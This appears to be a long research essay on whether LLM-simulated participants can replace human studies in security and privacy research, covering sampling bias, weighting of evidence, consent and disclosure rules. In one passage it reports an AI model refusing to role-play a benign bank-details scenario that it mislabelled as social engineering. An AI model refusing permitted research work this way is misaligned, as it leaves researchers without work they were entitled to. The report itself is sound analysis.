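According to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, someone with five automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only about $22 from Pew's panel. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can enrol five times. Random samples can still mislead if pollsters weight them badly.

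Estimates of how often participants use AI to write their answers vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in summer 2025. Typing and pasting patterns suggested AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers had no way to confirm who had used a chatbot, so these figures measure only suspected use.

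Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 of their submissions on Prolific, and found AI help in 1%. Of those cases, 64% came from 5% of the workers. The count excludes help from other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. Enforcement also seems weak, since researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions.

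AI-written answers are a good reason to distrust a survey, but they don't justify preferring a simulation, because a survey in which chatbots wrote 80% of the answers is already close to a simulation.

Even honest participants may differ from a product's users. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, put 30 of Pew's security and privacy questions to online samples and compared the answers with those of Pew's random sample. On average, 29% of the Mechanical Turk answers would have had to change to match Pew's distribution, compared with 13% for a Prolific sample balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. The Prolific sample was close to Pew's on perceptions (5%) and past experiences (7%). It was far off on knowledge (23%), where its participants knew more about security than the public does, and on behaviour (22%), where the questions were mostly about social media use.

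*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* draws a practical lesson from such comparisons.

This 2026 guide accepts samples of whoever is easy to recruit, if researchers state which population the result describes and don't describe "350 crowdworkers" as "users". Few studies do more than include a caveat. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of work from 2008 to 2018, found 30 studies of end users that discussed whether their results would generalise, but only seven that took steps to ensure they would.

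Old results are another target for simulations, and researchers seldom check them. In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) found only 24 replications, none of them exact, in ten years of papers from 13 conferences and workshops. But age alone does not discredit a study. Ortloff, Huschina and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2015 comparison of experts' and ordinary users' security habits, and note that an earlier repeat in 2019 had found only minor changes in experts' advice and ordinary users' behaviour.

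For many security decisions, the most serious flaw of surveys is that they record what people say they would do rather than what they do. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) showed 2,092 people real software-update messages and compared their answers with records from 517,932 computers whose owners had received the same messages. The typical respondent said they would update within a week, but the typical owner took a few weeks. Respondents who were asked what they would tell a friend to do typically recommended updating at once.

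The survey also missed the effects of wording. Owners updated more slowly when a message mentioned a restart and faster when it mentioned only security, but neither detail made a measurable difference to survey answers. The computer records were at least five years older than the survey, which may explain part of the gap. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) avoided that problem by following 122 people for six weeks and found that only a few of the behaviours they reported correlated with what they did.

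A flaw in the human study supports the simulation only if correcting it would move the human result closer to the simulated one. Suppose the 52% had come from an online survey in which 18% of respondents were bogus and all of them said yes. Acceptance among the genuine respondents would then be 41%, even further from the simulation's 72%. Participants who overestimate their own willingness to accept, or who are unusually knowledgeable, would probably inflate acceptance too. To defend the 72%, a critic needs a flaw that lowered measured acceptance, such as a sample drawn from customers who had already dismissed the prompt twice. The company's study has none of these problems, because it chose users at random and recorded what they did.

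### Weighing the two results

One way to combine conflicting estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, so that a result with twice the uncertainty gets a quarter of the weight. The uncertainty has to include possible bias:

uncertainty² = standard error² + typical bias²

"Typical bias" means the usual size of the systematic error on similar questions, in either direction. The human study has a standard error of 2.5 points. The simulation's is only 0.45, but suppose its typical bias is 15 points, which is within the range of errors that pollsters have measured. Its total uncertainty is then about 15 points, and its weight is:

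2.5² / (2.5² + 15²) ≈ 2.7%

The combined estimate is 52 + 0.027 × 20 = 52.5%, well short of the 60% that the company requires.

| Typical bias of simulation, in points | Typical bias of human study, in points | Weight of simulation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 71.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 40% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 0 | 2.7% | 52.5% |
| 15 | 10 | 32% | 58.4% |
| 15 | 15 | 51% | 62.1% |

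If the human study is unbiased, the simulation can move the estimate above 60% only if its typical bias is about 3 points or less. With a bias that small, the 20-point gap between the two results would be about five times their combined uncertainty, which should almost never happen. A gap of 20 points would be unremarkable if the typical bias were 15 points. The gap is therefore evidence against the assumption that the simulation's bias is small enough to justify following it.

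A million simulated users would only make the result look more precise, as *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns. The standard error would fall from 0.45 to 0.045 points, but the typical bias would still be 15 points and the weight still 2.7%. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found biases of 24% to 86% from simulated answers alone, and under 5% after correcting them with human answers. With a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for this correction worked better than using them all to train the model.

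Nobody can tell how large the bias is from the simulated answers alone. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a firm that has not yet run its survey has only the questions, the answer options and the model's predictions. The model might be good at predicting who would pay more for an oat-milk latte and bad at predicting who would ban gas stoves, but the firm could not know this without comparing the predictions with people's answers.

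The last row of the table shows the most favorable case here for a simulation without a proven record. If the human study is as unreliable as the simulation, the combined estimate passes 60%. But its uncertainty is then nearly 11 points, so the chance that true acceptance exceeds 60% is only about 58%, which is a weak basis for leaving millions of accounts without a second step.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. A model that has learned from surveys may repeat respondents' exaggerated promises of good behaviour, and its result would then add less information than its weight suggests.

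### Disagreement as a reason for a better study

When a simulation contradicts a human study in a high-stakes decision, these figures support running a better human study rather than switching to the simulation. The contradiction is still some evidence against the original study. Suppose one human study in ten is badly wrong, and simulations contradict 80% of the bad studies and 40% of the sound ones. A contradiction then raises the chance that the study is bad from 10% to 18%. That may justify checking the study, but it is far too little to justify reversing the decision.

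The check is often cheap. Tang and colleagues collected 800 answers from their balanced Prolific sample in 49 hours for $2,784. The two-factor company could run a better check by showing the prompt to another 2,000 randomly chosen users, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

A new study has to fix the suspected flaw. If the problem is bogus respondents, a larger sample from the same website will make the estimate more precise but leave the error in place. If the problem is that people overstate their good habits, the team needs to record their behaviour. The new study should otherwise change as little as possible. Mack and colleagues found that about two-thirds of replications changed several aspects of the original, which makes it hard to tell whether a different result comes from the people or the method. They recommend that researchers list and justify every change.

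A team can abuse the rule by re-examining only the results it dislikes. Suppose true acceptance is 58% and the team wants to see at least 60%. Each study of 400 users has about a 21% chance of showing that, so a team that allows itself three attempts has about an even chance of getting the result it wants. It would then have overruled the human evidence while appearing to collect more of it. To prevent this, the team can fix the design and size of the new study in advance and report both results.

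### Urgent decisions and staged release

Sometimes there is no time for another study. If attackers are already using stolen passwords, the company may have to choose a login policy within hours. It can compare the harm each choice would do if it were wrong. Requiring a second step unnecessarily would annoy many users and lock out some who have no phone to hand, while wrongly keeping it optional would leave accounts open to the attack. The company could require the second step only for logins from new devices, offer locked-out users another way in, and set a date for reviewing the policy, since an emergency measure can otherwise become permanent with no human study to support it.

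The option that seems more protective is not always safer, as with the location alert that could expose someone leaving a violent partner.

With a little more time, the company can release the optional version to 1% of accounts first. These must be chosen at random, because people who volunteer for early versions are probably keener on new features. A sample of 100,000 users would measure acceptance to within about 0.3 percentage points. If the true figure is 52%, the trial leaves 20,000 more accounts unprotected than forecast, whereas a full release would leave 2 million more.

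A staged release is itself a human study, and it protects people only if the error shows up quickly. A company will notice low enrolment quickly, but it may not quickly notice an overly generous permission default unless it also asks some users about individual requests, as the Portuguese permission study did. If a single error could put someone in physical danger, even a release to 1% of users exposes those users to that danger.

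### Where the rule is too strict

A new study is a waste of money when both results lead to the same decision. If the human study had shown 52% and the simulation 40%, the company would require a second step either way. The rule is also unnecessary for minor choices that a team can easily reverse, such as the order of two items in a settings menu.

A simulation can also reveal a fault that people can confirm directly. Suppose one simulated user skips the second login step by pressing the browser's back button, which none of the 400 participants in the human study did. An engineer can try the same steps in a minute, and if they work, the company should fix the fault even though the human study missed it.

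The hardest exception is when a weak human study contradicts a simulation with a good record. Suppose a company has compared its model with real users' recorded behaviour on dozens of randomly selected login prompts and found a typical error of 5 points. Its only human evidence on a new prompt is a small survey of intentions, with a typical error of 15 points. The simulation should then get about 90% of the weight, and it would be a mistake to insist on the survey merely because people filled it in. For a moderate-stakes decision, the company could reasonably follow the simulation.

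No published simulation of security or privacy behaviour appears to have such a record yet, though simulations using better models could achieve one. Even then, a company able to collect that record could usually test the new prompt on real users within days, and that delay would normally be worth accepting if an error could do serious and lasting harm.

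## Why a prediction of people's answers is not their judgement

A simulation with a proven record could deserve more weight than a weak survey when a company wants to know how many people will turn on two-factor login. That record would be poor evidence that people think requiring two-factor login is fair, and it could not show that the company is entitled to require it.

### Acceptance, approval and permission

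The designer of Flemings and Annavaram's healthcare assistant has to decide whether telling relatives about a user's mental health would be appropriate. "Appropriate" could mean that people will accept the sharing, that they approve of it, or that it ought to be allowed.

Suppose a health app tells a user's closest relative when the user starts treatment for depression. The setting is on by default, and after six months 85% of users have left it on. But when researchers explain the setting to a random sample of all users, only 40% think the app should send the message. Some had never noticed the setting, and others worried that turning it off would look like hiding something.

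Now suppose that 90% approve after a full explanation. The other 10% include a man whose brother would mock him and a woman whose husband would use the diagnosis in a custody dispute. Other users can't waive these two people's objections, and the app could satisfy nearly everyone by leaving the setting off until a user turns it on. So even very high approval doesn't establish that the default ought to be allowed. A practice can also be justified despite low approval. Most users might dislike the idea of a clinician phoning a relative without permission, yet the clinician could be right to do so if a patient is about to kill himself.

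One real person in the PrivacySim data agreed that it usually bothers them when online companies ask for personal information, but also reported often giving chatbots identifiers such as a name, email address or phone number. A model that predicted "often" would be right about the behaviour, but a designer who read the prediction as approval would probably be wrong. Flemings and Annavaram suggest simulation as a proxy for privacy norms as well as preferences, but the questions from this source study cover only how often people share.

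### How researchers measure a privacy norm

Contextual integrity describes any flow of information by five features: who sends it, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is passed on (the transmission principle). Researchers write short scenarios that vary these features and ask people to judge each one. For instance, Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum asked people whether the sharing in such scenarios met their privacy expectations.

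One version of a survey might say that the health app tells a user's sister about the depression treatment because the user named her as an emergency contact. A second version might change only the condition, saying that the app tells her by default. If 70% of one random group find the first version acceptable and 25% of another find the second acceptable, the change in condition accounts for about 45 percentage points. The grid of smart-assistant questions whose answers NARRIVA's personas predicted came from a survey of this kind.

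These surveys measure approval, which helps in deciding what ought to be allowed. But Nissenbaum does not treat existing expectations as final, because an established practice can be unjust and a new one can break a norm for good reason. Norms for AI agents are still forming, so there may have been no settled expectations for a model to learn.

In a survey, researchers write the scenario and respondents judge it, so respondents can reject what the researchers took for granted. That check disappears when a model does both. Suppose that, because of its training, a model rarely accounts for the possibility that a controlling husband may insist on being his wife's emergency contact. It will probably not write a scenario about such a husband, and it will probably report no problem when it judges its own scenario about emergency contacts, so running it a thousand times would not reveal the omission.

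### A test with the right answers fixed in advance

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, came close to this arrangement, although for a different purpose. They had language models write scenarios, check them and then play two characters in conversation. One character holds private information, such as a bank account number, and the other tries to obtain it. The scenarios fall into four types, which the researchers illustrate with a home address on a shopping site:

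| Type | Does the activity require the address? | Who asks for it? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No, shoppers are comparing laptops | Another shopper | Withhold |
| II | No, shoppers are comparing laptops | A shopper who works for a courier firm | Withhold |
| III | Yes, a purchase needs delivering | The shop's marketing team | Withhold |
| IV | Yes, a purchase needs delivering | The delivery team | Share |

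The score is the share of conversations in which the holder does the right thing, so a holder who never shares anything would score perfectly on the first three types and zero on the fourth. A text search and a language model each check whether the holder disclosed the information, and a person settles any disagreement.

In the basic set-up, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, holders withheld the information in every Type I conversation and shared it in every Type IV conversation. They gave it to the wrong person more often in Type III than in Type II. In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman that he could not discuss her citizenship case without her Social Security number. When she asked for proof of his identity, he warned that delay would endanger her status, and she gave him the number. Holders with a sceptical background story shared less, but sometimes kept refusing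 people who were entitled to the information.

Ebead and colleagues offer the model as a way to study how sharing and refusal develop during a conversation, and they say the Type III disclosures suggest that it can reproduce a pattern relevant to real scams. They don't claim to have measured anyone's privacy norms or how often real people would give in. They also warn that the activities and roles differ between types, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to any one feature.

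The researchers derived the right answers by applying the theory, and no respondent judged the scenarios. This matters little when the case involves a scammer and a Social Security number, but it matters more in one of the additional scenarios. A woman has asked her employer's benefits desk for an estimate that depends on her marital status. While discussing the benefits guide with her, a fellow employee asks what status she gave the desk, and she answers that she is married. The model counts this as an inappropriate disclosure. Many people would see nothing wrong with telling a colleague that, and a survey would have let them say so.

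The health app would be harder still, because someone would have to decide whether the sister is entitled to know about the depression before placing her in the table. That is the question the designer wanted to answer. The method requires people to have agreed on a norm before it can test whether an assistant follows it.

### The participation argument

Even an accurate forecast of people's approval might not be enough. The argument for this runs as follows:

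1. People who bear a serious risk from a decision have a claim to be heard before someone makes it.
2. Being heard includes being able to agree, to refuse and to object to the question.
3. A simulated participant cannot do any of these things on a real person's behalf.
4. So consulting simulated participants does not satisfy the claim, however accurate they are.

The first premise has a long history in public planning. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that real participation redistributes power to people whom politics and the economy have excluded. The paper derives two values from her work. Representation means that a decision reflects and responds to people's needs, and inclusion means that those people have some power over it. The premise needs a limit, because a company can't consult everyone about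 the order of items in a menu. It is strongest where the possible harm is serious and people cannot easily avoid it. For example, a default that lets apps copy contact lists exposes people who have never used the phone.

Agnew and colleagues support the second premise by listing powers that participants have and that developers would otherwise keep for themselves. These include withholding data, opting out, expressing discontent and resisting. A participant who thinks a study is unethical can also report it to a regulator or a journalist.

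Models sometimes refuse, but that does not make the third premise false. When Ebead and colleagues tried Claude Haiku 4.5, it declined to play the characters at all, even in a scenario where a university worker needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. It described the set-up as a social engineering attack, but no student had refused anything. The researchers reported these refusals separately because a model declining to take part is different from a person deciding whether to share. A better simulation might produce the objection a student would make, which would be useful to know, but it would still be a prediction.

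Agnew and colleagues based their position on a review of 16 proposals to replace human participants (13 papers and reports and three commercial products). Fourteen cited speed or scale as a motive, eight cost, eight more diverse data and six protecting participants from harm. Ten were broadly in favour of replacement, five were mixed and one was critical. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical faults of the time, such as invented facts, might disappear, and that these faults never weakened the case for protecting participants. They object most strongly to simulating marginalised groups in the name of diversity, because this makes the data look more inclusive without giving those groups any more influence.

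They add a third value, understanding, and explain it with a story. A researcher is testing two website designs when an alien wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on the seven-point preference scale. She can't count this as a vote for the first design, because she has no reason to think a preference caused the movement. She can, however, imagine being in a human participant's position. This matters to a team that wants to know why people object to a data use, but much less to one that only wants to forecast clicks and has checked its forecasts against real users.

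### Nineteen researchers interview a model

Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, asked 19 researchers to try simulating a participant between March and June 2024. Each researcher brought a transcript from a recent interview study, described a similar participant to GPT-4-turbo and interviewed the model in that role for 30 to 45 minutes. They then compared the model's answers with those of their human participants.

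At first, many were impressed. Henri (the names are pseudonyms) had studied older adults, and the model's remarks about having little control over daily life in a care home closely matched what they had told him. Over several exchanges, the researchers found six limitations:

- The answers lacked concrete people, places and events.
- It was unclear whose point of view they expressed.
- The researcher's own assumptions had too much influence.
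- Nobody could consent or exercise any agency.
- The views of some communities disappeared.
- The practice could make interview research seem dispensable.

In workplace privacy, it especially matters whose point of view the simulated answers express. Elliot, who studies software that manages workers, noticed that the simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers often don't experience. A company that simulated its staff's reactions to monitoring software could mistake its own arguments for the software for its employees' opinions.

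The evidence on agency is most relevant to the participation argument. Daria had assumed that driving apps gave drivers little information, but some real drivers told her they had all the information they needed about their work history. The model, however, usually accepted a question's premise unless the prompt told it to disagree. Sophia recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a subject than he wanted to discuss. A model will often give an answer that a real person like him would have withheld.

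Kapania and colleagues also raise the issue of consent from the people whose writing trained the model. Workers may have discussed on Reddit how they resist an employer's demands without expecting a researcher to extract those tactics through a simulated interview. A privacy team that relies on such a model may benefit from the kind of data use it is supposed to scrutinise.

Most of the researchers opposed using simulation as the main source of data. Some thought it could help teach interview skills, test a list of questions or study hate groups that are dangerous to approach, but they agreed on none of these uses. Mario warned that even a simulated pilot study could send a project in the wrong direction.

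The study is good evidence of what skilled interviewers noticed in one 2024 model with fairly short personas, but weaker evidence about simulation in general. Newer models may well push back more often. All 19 interviewers worked in the United States, 16 of them in universities, and their profession stands to lose if simulated interviews become acceptable. William Agnew co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not an independent test of the earlier argument.

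### If the predictions were perfect

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?*, a member of the research team said that people contribute nuances that no simulation can supply, "no matter how good the technology is". This is a forecast about technology, and it could turn out to be wrong. If a model could always give a particular person's answers, including her objections and silences, would there still be a reason to ask her?

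Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about patients who cannot speak for themselves. Relatives are usually required to choose what the patient would have chosen, but in hypothetical cases they misjudge the patient's wishes about a third of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains the main worry about this design, which is that a decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than broad correlations with race, age or income. Most personas in privacy simulations rely on the same kind of correlation.

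Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version trained on the individual's own emails, medical records and answers to questions. Their later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), reports that another team's prototype, built with different methods, reached up to 70.6% accuracy, which made it about as accurate as relatives or slightly more so. They suggest that models based on interviews might reach 85%, citing an early result from Park and colleagues. But Park and colleagues had adjusted that figure for inconsistency in people's own answers, while the figures for relatives had no such adjustment, and their questions had little to do with medicine.

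In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) argue that a wish the patient has deliberately expressed should rank above even a highly accurate prediction. One of their reasons is that a written instruction is better evidence of what the patient wants, which would no longer be true if the prediction were perfect. The other comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called such instructions "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing one changes what doctors may do, so this reason would hold even against a perfect prediction. Similarly, someone may be certain that a friend would lend him her car, but he does not have her permission until she gives it.

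*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, separates two ideas of autonomy that fit the difference between a prediction and a judgement. Autonomy as authenticity requires decisions that match a person's preferences, which a perfect predictor would provide. Autonomy as sovereignty requires the person to inform herself, weigh the options and express a decision, and a predictor does nothing to help her do that. Neither does a relative who decides for her, so this objection to predictors has less force when a patient is unconscious.

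Earp and colleagues, who defend these predictors, agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and they propose an optional tool to support relatives and doctors. They also say the tool should sometimes follow a patient's deeper values instead of predicting her actual choice. For example, it should recommend an injection that she would have refused only because of an extreme fear of needles. That may be reasonable when nobody can talk to her. If she is awake, a doctor can discuss the fear with her but can't inject her on the theory that her refusal doesn't reflect her values. A company that inferred a customer would be happier sharing her location would have even less excuse for overriding her refusal.

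*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the medical rule's factual question, what the patient would have decided, from its moral claim that others should act on the answer. The moral claim is plausible because the patient cannot decide now. Most users of a phone or a health app can be asked, and medical ethics follows the wishes of adults who are able to decide for themselves.

Even a perfect predictor would need to know how the question is asked, because the answer can depend on it. People often respond to security prompts within seconds, as Chrome's users did. A user might share her diagnosis while hurrying through a sign-up page, but refuse after talking with other patients for an hour. Predictions of both answers could be correct, and someone would have to choose which answer should count. People also form opinions through being asked, because they learn facts and hear arguments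 they had not considered.

Some people care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided. If a user would say, "Ask me before you tell my family," a perfect predictor would predict that answer, and anyone who followed the prediction would have to ask her.

A user could also choose to let a predictor answer for her. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% would not. Delegation makes sense for phone permissions, since nobody can answer hundreds of requests a day. If a user tells her phone to answer as she would, and can inspect its choices and withdraw the instruction, the phone is acting under her authority. Agnew and colleagues similarly write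 that communities may want to give up their role in development, and that an inclusive process would ask them. But people can delegate only their own decisions, and a company that simulates its customers without telling them does not have their permission.

The perfect predictor would therefore make asking unnecessary for some decisions. A team choosing between two shades of blue, for example, needs no one's permission and could rely on the prediction alone. Asking would still matter when a decision needs a person's permission or when she has a claim to influence it.

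### Replies to the argument

An ordinary survey is not consent either. If 400 people approve of the health app's message to relatives, they have agreed only to answer a questionnaire and have authorised nothing for the app's other users. Agnew and colleagues similarly criticise shallow participation, in which people take part without gaining any voice or power. A human survey therefore does not satisfy the participation argument by itself, and replacing a short multiple-choice survey loses less than replacing interviews or a panel that can change the design. The simulation is still not equivalent to the survey, because a respondent can skip a question, complain in the comment box or stop halfway, and the company has at least heard from some of the people concerned. After either kind of study, the company would need a user's permission to send the message about her.

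Human panels also leave people out. Nadia, one of the interviewed researchers, said she may miss people who are seldom online because she often recruits through social media. Hearing from some people is not the same as hearing from everyone at risk, and a company should not claim to have consulted its customers when it has only consulted a panel of young volunteers. But a model trained largely on online writing may have missed the same people as Nadia. Simulations also often misportray the groups they are meant to add, and even an accurate portrayal would give those people no influence on the decision.

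The remedy is to look for them through clinics, carers or community groups. At-risk users are the hardest to consult, because asking them directly may put them in danger. For sensitive subjects, another interviewee, Nikita, recommended working with members of the community instead of using a model. A support organisation for survivors of abuse could review the health app's message without exposing any survivor. The organisation might represent some survivors badly, but they could challenge it, and it could refuse to endorse the design.

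The most persuasive reply is that simulation may introduce a viewpoint the designers had forgotten. The Ethiopian questionnaire about phones came to allow for widows in this way. Similarly, a simulated patient's answer might alert designers that the "closest relative" in the health app's records could be an estranged husband. They can check this against their own database and change the app without knowing how many patients would agree.

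This reply shows that simulated participants can improve a consultation, and that a rule against ever using them could leave some people's interests overlooked, but it gives no reason to count simulated approval. A simulated objection can be worth acting on because the reason behind it is sound, regardless of its source. But if a thousand simulated patients raise no objection to the message, the designers have learned only that the model produced none, and the patient with the estranged husband has still had no chance to refuse.

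## Rules proposed for the use of simulated participants

A company that wants to simulate its customers will find plenty of advice but few binding rules. Under the proposed rules, researchers would disclose how they ran the simulation, check it against real people on the same task, limit its use to piloting and generating hypotheses, and never use it for decision-critical or normative purposes. Most of these proposals come from academics and pollsters writing about published research. They have much less force inside companies, which make most of the decisions that affect users' security and privacy.

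### Advice from security researchers

Li and colleagues present three recommendations alongside SP-ABCBench. Teams should choose personas to suit the purpose, using tailored ones for behaviour and looser ones for attitudes. They should test their set-up on the relevant parts of the benchmark rather than assume that a larger model does better. They should also use simulation within work that experts already do, such as threat modelling (listing the ways an attacker could harm a system) and privacy impact assessments (examining the risks to people whose data a system uses). The experts judge which simulated concerns are plausible and which matter most. The first two recommendations may improve a simulation, but only the third limits what it may be used to decide.

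Giarimpampa and colleagues base their advice on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 to adapt the ethics of medical and behavioural research to research on computers and networks. It has four principles, and they apply each to simulated security experts:

- **Respect for persons:** models should add to what human experts say and not stand in for them.
- **Beneficence:** the benefit of extending a small survey has to outweigh the risk that someone mistakes a model's output for expert opinion.
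- **Justice:** models learn mostly from English and Western sources, so they may crowd out other views.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers need ethics approval for work with people and must keep to their legal and contractual obligations.

The analysis also covers those who take no part in the study, including the wider public and organisations that act on the results. If a hospital's security team ignores a type of alarm because simulated analysts called it unimportant, patients bear the risk.

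Giarimpampa and colleagues want researchers to disclose when and how they used generated answers, and to have people validate any finding before anyone acts on it, for example when responding to an attack. They also warn against putting sensitive information into prompts for outside services. This is a particular risk with simulated experts, because a persona detailed enough to resemble a real analyst might reveal which tools her employer uses and which alarms it ignores.

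### Disclosure

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* has the most detailed disclosure rules. Its 22 authors first submitted it to a journal in August 2025 and last revised it in June 2026. It separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do, and has specific rules for models used as subjects, its term for simulated participants.

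The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, changed its rules in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), research participants are human beings. A parent may answer for a child, but an AI-generated answer does not come from a participant. Researchers must label such answers and should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". In a March draft, AAPOR (2026) explained that naming the source of responses helps clarify how researchers got their data and whether the data are authentic.

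| What researchers disclose | Software-engineering guidelines | AAPOR's code |
|---|---|---|
| Use of simulated participants | Must | Required |
| Model name and version | Must | No separate item, but researchers must describe how they generated the answers |
| Date of the study | Must | Required |
| Prompts | Must publish all of them, or should publish summaries if confidentiality prevents this | Required for instructions to "chatbots", which probably include prompts |
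| Persona settings | Must | Part of describing how they generated the answers |
| Reason for replacing people | Must | No such item |
| Human checks on the output | Should compare with real answers | Must describe any checks, or state that this is unknown |
| Limitations | Must discuss, including stereotypes | Must include a general statement that covers AI tools |

AAPOR also requires reporting the number of human responses. This may be the most useful figure, because "10,400 responses" could consist of answers from 400 people and 10,000 predictions.

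Neither set of rules binds everyone. The software-engineering guidelines apply to authors who choose to follow them, though a journal's reviewers may use them too. The guidelines also cite an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) authorship policy that requires authors to describe in their methods section any AI used in the research itself. That policy covers CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, because ACM publishes its papers, but not conferences with other publishers, such as USENIX Security. AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow its code, but only its members are committed to it. Members must disclose their methods when they release results to the public or to a client, which would usually exclude a phone maker's internal memo.

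Outsiders can catch a missing label only if they can see how the study was done. *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026) describes what looked like an ordinary opinion poll in a news report. Readers could discover by following the links that the start-up Aaru had simulated it, and Axios later published a clarification. AAPOR members promise to give investigators of a formal complaint enough detail for another researcher to evaluate the study, but someone has to suspect a problem before they complain.

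Reviews of published research suggest that many authors disclose too little. The software-engineering guidelines cite a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 security and software-engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper contained at least one error specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these errors. In another review, Angermeir and colleagues found 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. The papers in both reviews predate the guidelines, so they illustrate the problem the rules address but provide no evidence on whether the rules work.

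A team can fully disclose its final simulation without revealing how it arrived at it. In the SP-ABCBench test of a privacy-policy link, one kind of persona made the link look useless and another made it look nearly essential. A company could try both, keep the result it preferred, and truthfully publish the model, persona and prompt that produced it. The software-engineering guidelines say only that authors "should" describe how they developed their prompts. A stricter rule would require them to list every set-up they tried, with its result.

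### Validation against people

Under the software-engineering guidelines, authors "should" compare a model's answers with human answers, but they don't have to. An author could therefore replace every participant with a model and still meet each "must" by justifying the replacement, disclosing her methods and discussing the limitations. The limitations she must discuss include the "fundamental inability of LLMs to truly simulate human behavior". This is an odd requirement for every author, since researchers often run studies to test how well models simulate people.

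The guidelines are firmer about the common shortcut of treating agreement among models as proof of accuracy. They suggest that authors who replace human judgement show agreement above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Authors should also check a sample against human judgements, because several models may share a bias.

AAPOR's task force on AI addresses what the check should cover. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn against assuming that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or that it will keep doing well in future. Researchers should not rely on models alone to evaluate other models' work either. They propose four criteria:

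- validity, or whether the model is doing the intended task
- performance, or how well it does it
- sensitivity, or how much the results change with the prompt, input or model
- reliability, or whether repeated runs agree

By this standard, the check that Li and colleagues recommend is only a start. A set-up that scores well on SP-ABCBench has matched people in old experiments but may still fail to match them on a new permission prompt.

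Rothschild and colleagues deliberately set no universal pass mark, because the right one depends on the use. A team still needs to know how much evidence a good record provides. Suppose a company picks past design choices at random and checks whether its simulation chooses the design that real users responded to better. If it is right five times out of five, the 95% lower limit on its accuracy is only 55%:

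0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

To show with 95% confidence that its simulated participants are right at least 90% of the time, the company would need 29 correct results out of 29, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. This record would apply only to new choices of the same kind.

A reviewer can see that a paper has no human comparison and ask for one, but nobody inside a company is required to ask. The rule is also unclear about whether "the same task" means the same question, which would rule out replacing the human study, or a similar one, in which case someone has to decide how similar it must be.

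### Piloting and hypothesis generation

Limiting simulated participants to pilot and exploratory work has the widest support. Giarimpampa and colleagues accept simulated experts for piloting questionnaires and generating hypotheses. Rothschild and colleagues see particularly serious risks in using synthetic answers beyond "clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work, or exploratory diagnostics". Their task force report is advice to people who run surveys. AAPOR's council accepted the report, but the opinions in it are the task force's own.

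The proposals conflict when a team uses a simulated pilot to choose which designs to test on people, for example by simulating nine login prompts and testing only the best three with human participants. One rule permits this as exploratory work, while another forbids it as decision-critical.

Relying on simulated participants could also erode research skills over time. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) worry that political parties will stop running human focus groups if simulated ones are always ready first. Staff would get less practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and could not quickly regain that skill in a crisis. They base this prediction on older research about automation, and parties that never ran focus groups may have little to lose. But a security team that simulates every pilot study could lose its skills in the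 same way. If a simulation later contradicts a human study, the team may have nobody left who can run a better human study.

People outside the team are unlikely to notice when a simulated pilot becomes the only study. A simple safeguard would be to write down, before running the simulation, which human study will follow, when it will take place and what result would change the design. If the human study is then cancelled, the record will show that the simulation replaced it.

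### Decision-critical and normative use

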